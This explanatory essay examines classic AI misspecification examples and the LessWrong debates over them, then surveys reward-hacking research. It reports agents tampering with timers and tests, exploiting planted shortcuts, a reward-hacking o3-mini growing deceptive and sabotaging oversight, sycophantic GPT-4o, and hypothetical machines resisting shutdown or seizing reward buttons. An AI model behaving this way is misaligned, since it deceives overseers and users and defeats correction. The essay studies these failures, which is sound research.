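The goals in the examples are also very short. Under a LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a commenter quoted a complaint that he was attacking a straw man, because nobody seriously thinks a simple goal would be enough. The complaint added that even Hibbard had complex goals in mind when he wrote about keeping people happy, though he explained them badly. This is partly fair, because a disaster that follows from "maximize pleasure" is good evidence against very short goals but much weaker evidence against long, detailed ones.

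Critics should not treat an illustration as a prediction. Marcus wrote that the computer "might" put us on a drip, and Muehlhauser that the machine "might" find it easier to rewire us. Omohundro made the stronger claim that machines "will" resist being switched off, but he began the sentence with "Without special precautions". Loosemore quoted these words in 2014, but a year later he wrote that Omohundro was convinced every AI will turn into a psychopath "no matter how well it is designed", which implies that precautions would not help.

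The illustrations do leave out the step Loosemore doubted most. Allen complained that Yudkowsky asks us to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine and gives no clue how it got there. Loosemore did not believe that a machine with such a rigid mind could ever become a superintelligence. An example that starts with a finished superintelligence assumes he was wrong, so it cannot be evidence against him.

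## Do systems that understand us behave as the examples say?

The people who argued about these examples between 2001 and 2015 had no machine they could ask about them. Companies have since built language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing and are then trained further to be helpful. A current model can usually give a sensible explanation of why a dopamine drip is not what anyone means by happiness, and if you ask it to make you smile, it will probably tell you a joke.

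Whether this refutes the examples depends on what we take them to claim. They might claim that the machine misunderstands what we want, that it understands but isn't motivated to do it, or that it maximizes one quantity without limit. The second can be true when the other two are false. For example, a student who copies answers in an exam understands what the exam is for and isn't motivated by that purpose, but he stops when he has his grade.

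### The argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, posted on LessWrong on 5 October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic, naming Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares. He began by saying that he was not accusing them of having thought AIs would fail to understand human values, an accusation that others had made and that he considered unfair.

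His complaint was about a problem between getting a machine to understand our values and getting it to care about them. Designers who want U, the machine's rule, to match V, the rule for what they want, need something they can consult that will score any outcome they describe. A machine that merely understands our values may not provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. MIRI called this the value identification problem, and its researchers often treated it as hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI.

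Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving this problem, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an ordinary person and gave its judgments openly, in words. Engineers could therefore use a later model's answers as the score for another machine. He claimed that MIRI had described two hard problems, specifying the goal and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

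He also had good evidence about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If so, a machine that understood English would arrive just before one that could take over, and nobody would have time to use it. Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. This affects Bensinger's 2013 argument, which relied on programmers having to write the goal before any machine could understand what they meant.

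### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of our wishes mattered because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which is a different and harder task than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the mechanism if anyone could build one, but they are not the main difficulty. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned.

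In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay that critics often cited against him. In the essay, someone in a wheelchair tries to save their mother from a burning building with the Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome more likely. They ask for a greater distance between her and the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

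In the note, Yudkowsky objects that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to find it very hard to understand or predict human values. He says this "would obviously be false", and that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". The Pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so it cannot misunderstand any. The essay is about how much information a safe wish would have to contain, and he meant it to show how much people would have to get a superintelligence to value.

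The note describes the essay accurately but doesn't address Barnett's argument. He agreed that a safe wish needs all that information, but thought GPT-4 could supply it. In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a reader summarized the dispute as being about how long a description of human values has to be. According to the reader, Yudkowsky thinks it is so long that the values won't get into a machine by chance, while Barnett thinks it is now very short because the code can just ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this summary of his side.

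Somebody objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would lack context and be far too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model could be part of the machine and follow the machine's reasoning.

Another commenter doubted that a short description helps much. A machine that knows more about the world can describe every goal more briefly, including the bad ones. Suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, and that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. The odds in favour of a bad goal over a good one are then

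2^(length of the good goal − length of the bad goal).

If the good goal takes 100 bits and the bad one 90, the odds favor the bad goal by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A machine that knew more might need only 20 bits and 10 bits, but the odds would be the same. Knowledge helps only if it narrows the gap. At 20 bits and 18 bits, the odds fall to 4 to 1. Nobody knows these lengths for a real network, so the argument does not show that Barnett was wrong. But he would need to establish that knowledge narrows the gap.

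Some readers asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not have them. Vojta Kovarik, who agreed with Yudkowsky about what MIRI had always argued, gave one of the more useful answers. He wrote that current language models do care about our preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful AIs care about them robustly. Such AIs must not also care about other things, must carry the right lesson into new situations, and must not break down when they pursue a goal much harder. His view is easier to test than the claim that a machine "doesn't care", because he said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without extra filters.

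In another LessWrong exchange, someone told Barnett that good behaviour from weak AIs was exactly what Bostrom had predicted. Barnett replied that this would matter only if the models were pretending, and he saw no sign that they were. His opponent pointed out that a machine needn't pretend, since the one in Bostrom's example of the project's sponsor can sincerely try to please him until it thinks of the electrodes. Barnett granted that the problem might become very hard above some level of ability, but thought the evidence so far should still count for something. His opponent agreed, saying that machines had learned a great deal about the world before they became good at pursuing goals in it, which gave safety researchers a better start than the opposite order would have.

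### Hibbard's plan, argued over again

In 2022, commenters in a LessWrong discussion of counterarguments to AI risk argued again about the smiley-face example. One complained that the smiley-face machine was a "superficial strawman version" of Hibbard's proposal. Another replied that defenders of the example had been explaining for a decade that an AI will know what we care about but not care about it.

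The first commenter thought this missed the point, because "learning human values" can mean two things. It can mean that a superintelligence learns them as facts about the world, which nobody in the thread disputed. It can also mean that engineers train an early program to recognize happiness and then use its judgements as the goal of a more powerful machine. Hibbard had proposed this second approach, and Yudkowsky objected to the early program.

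A passage from *Magical Categories*, quoted by another commenter, supports this reading. In it, Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication", because no training data can fully mark out a category like "good". So he was making a claim about what a program can learn from examples, not only about what it would care about afterwards. That claim looks weaker than it did in 2008, because large neural networks have learned vague human concepts surprisingly well. The opponent admitted that this had probably surprised Yudkowsky, as it had most people, but still expected machines to understand goodness fully only when it was too late to change their goals.

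Neither of them thought Hibbard's 2001 plan would work. The opponent's best reason was that the people who label the examples make mistakes. Suppose labellers watch 100 short videos and mark everyone in them as happy, but ten of the videos show miserable people who are good at acting happy. Training would favour a program that recognized whatever convinces the labellers, because it would match all 100 labels, while a program that recognized real happiness would match only 90. A powerful machine guided by the favoured program would produce scenes that looked happy to anyone who watched for a few seconds.

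### An agent that earns reward when you smile

In the same year, a researcher posted a new version of the smile example on LessWrong. In it, you watch an AI agent through a webcam and press a reward button whenever it does something that makes you smile. The agent practises on harder and harder tasks until it is generally intelligent. The researcher asked what the agent would do next and what exactly would go wrong.

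Some people would answer that the agent paralyses your face, as in Bostrom's make-us-smile case. The researcher thought this answer assumed too much about how the agent works internally. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Training might therefore produce many separate habits, such as telling a joke when a person is nearby, without producing the single goal of making people smile. The researcher still expected something to go wrong, but didn't know what.

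This challenges the claim that the machine maximizes one quantity. Bostrom's machine has its goal from the start and judges every method by it. An agent made of habits might never compare jokes with paralysis as ways to make people smile. It could do harm when two habits clashed or none applied, but the harm would be hard to predict from the word "smile".

One commenter explained how an agent's old habits could survive even after it discovered a better method. Suppose the agent uses an old habit nine times out of ten and a new method once, and each use of the habit earns one unit of reward, for a total of 9. If the new method earns 1.1 units per use, it gets too little reinforcement to catch up, but if it earns 10, it starts to take over. Seizing the reward button would presumably earn enough to take over, so the habits protect us only as long as the agent doesn't try it. The commenter meant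 the argument mainly for systems that don't yet plan strategically.

Others expected training to produce a few simple goals, because it favours compact programs and a general problem-solver with a handful of goals is more compact than a separate rule for every situation. One person agreed, but only for agents trained on many different tasks, and thought that training on smiles alone would produce habits. Another expected separate habits in less intelligent systems and larger, unified goals in more intelligent ones. A commenter who had often told stories like this one said they were never meant as predictions, and that the reason for telling them was that nobody knew how to rule them out.

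One reader pointed out that a model trained on human writing already knows it would get more reward by pressing the button itself. The researcher answered that the model knows this only as a fact, just as we know about the reward centres in our brains without mainly wanting to stimulate them. Yudkowsky used the same distinction between knowing and wanting to explain why a machine might ignore our values, but here it is a reason to doubt that a machine would press its own reward button.

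### Passing the test without doing the work

Researchers can now study reward hacking, which resembles perverse instantiation on a small scale. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The score corresponds to U and the intended task to V.

In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and, in a preliminary evaluation, similar behavior by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites both findings. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, the METR cases involved visible tests, stored answers and tampering with the timer used to measure performance. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different studies, because the rates depend on the task and the software around the model.

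They also describe a comparison between two closely related models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that training for results teaches models to look for loopholes, though a difference between one pair of models is not proof. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model that cheats knows it is cheating.

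The researchers behind *BAITBENCH* (2026) looked for evidence of that. They planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave the tasks to agents, language models that can run code and use other tools. Two automated judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted these runs by what the agents had written about their work. (The last three counts below come from subtracting the published totals.)

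| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Discussed only whether the result would hold on new data | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness, or wrote nothing usable | 52 | 7.6% |

The second row is better evidence than the first that a machine can understand what we want without being motivated to do it. An agent that proudly reports a shortcut may have misunderstood the task and believed the shortcut was allowed. In the second row's 113 runs, the agents doubted their method and submitted it anyway. But they admitted their doubts, unlike Bostrom's machine, which hides its plan.

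In this experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hacked the reward in 50.9 per cent of 112 runs with one set of agent software and in 58.0 per cent of the matching runs with another. The shortcuts were planted as bait, so we can infer little from these figures about how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied what happens in a model before it starts to cheat. The models worked on coding tasks with an imperfect checker. Two other models scored their reasoning from 0 to 5 on whether it showed them assessing the solution against the intended task, predicting what the checker would accept, and finding a way to exploit the difference. The researchers also probed the models directly for this knowledge. Only models that showed this knowledge visibly cheated, and both the knowledge and the cheating appeared only above a certain model size.

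This is hard to reconcile with the hope that a machine clever enough to see the difference between the score and the task will choose the task. But the researchers also found that a model's safety behaviour could partly stop it from using what it knew about the checker to cheat.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some support to the claim that machines misunderstand. The paper adapts a set of simple games from 2017 in which the player sees one score and the researchers keep a hidden safety score. Leading models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one, without being trained on the games. Some models that behaved safely did so only because they had misunderstood the game. The bad results are ambiguous too, since a model that cannot see the safety score may not know what the researchers want.

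*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a more worrying result. OpenAI researchers trained one version of o3-mini to hack its rewards and compared it with an ordinary version. As training went on, the reward-hacking version became more deceptive about tools and more likely to sabotage oversight, while the ordinary version became less so. The reward-hacking version seems to have learned something broader than how to get a high score on its training tasks. This looks more like bad behavior spreading to new situations than like the pursuit of a single quantity.

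None of these experiments shows a machine maximizing anything without limit. Most could not have, because a program that has passed every test cannot score any higher.

### Training on approval

Many companies train their chat models in a way that resembles Hibbard's 2001 plan. They first train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then use its scores as the reward for the chat model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* explains that the chat model often learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model, and may get high scores for incoherent text. An incoherent answer with a high score is a modest version of the molecular smiley face. This can happen even if the chat model misunderstands nothing, because the mistake is in the reward model.

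The best-known case of a model trained on approval is less strange. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that had been limiting flattery. It had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible.

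A thumbs-up is a proxy for a helpful answer, much as a smile is a proxy for happiness. People often like flattery, so a model can earn good ratings without helping them. This fits the claim that a machine can understand what we want without being motivated by it, if we assume that GPT-4o could have explained why flattery is bad advice. The case does not support the claim about unlimited maximization. Training had made the model too agreeable, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it was planning to collect more ratings. People also noticed the problem and corrected it, which the designers in Yudkowsky's example cannot do.

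### Ordinary requests

The evidence supports the critics most clearly on misunderstanding. People routinely give language models vague requests, and the models mostly interpret them as intended. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail badly at filling a cauldron. Loosemore also deserves some credit, because he expected networks to handle an idea like happiness more sensibly than logical rules would. But he also thought the danger came from designs built on explicit symbols, and the models that cheat in these experiments are neural networks.

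The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a broader case for moderate optimism in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published late in 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He complained that people who worry about AI tend to learn only from the bad cases. He argued that good behaviour in a new situation must count as evidence that the problem is easier, if strange behaviour counts as evidence that it is hard. He thought fairly basic training had produced good behaviour that carries over to new situations reasonably well. When models did misbehave, they mostly pursued goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task, and he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal.

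Carlsmith also argued that these machines might be easier to guide than the ones in the examples because they learn from human writing. This gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which later training can build on. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it directly. This difference weakens the comparison, which MIRI also made, between machines and people who use contraceptives. Carlsmith agreed that a machine can know what honesty is without caring about it, but thought that having the concept early makes caring more likely.

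He also questioned whether a machine's motives have to be exactly right. They would have to be if we let it reshape the world freely, as the machines in the examples do. A machine that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power could have fairly strange motives and still be safe, as long as it refused whenever it mattered. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make.

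Carlsmith did not think this solved the problem. A machine that refuses certain actions may look for the nearest one it doesn't refuse, as Bostrom's machine does each time its designers add a condition. And the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in an untested situation. When machines are cleverer than we are and have strange motives, he considered it "extremely dangerous" to rely on them to turn down power over us, and he wanted people to stop doing so as soon as they could.
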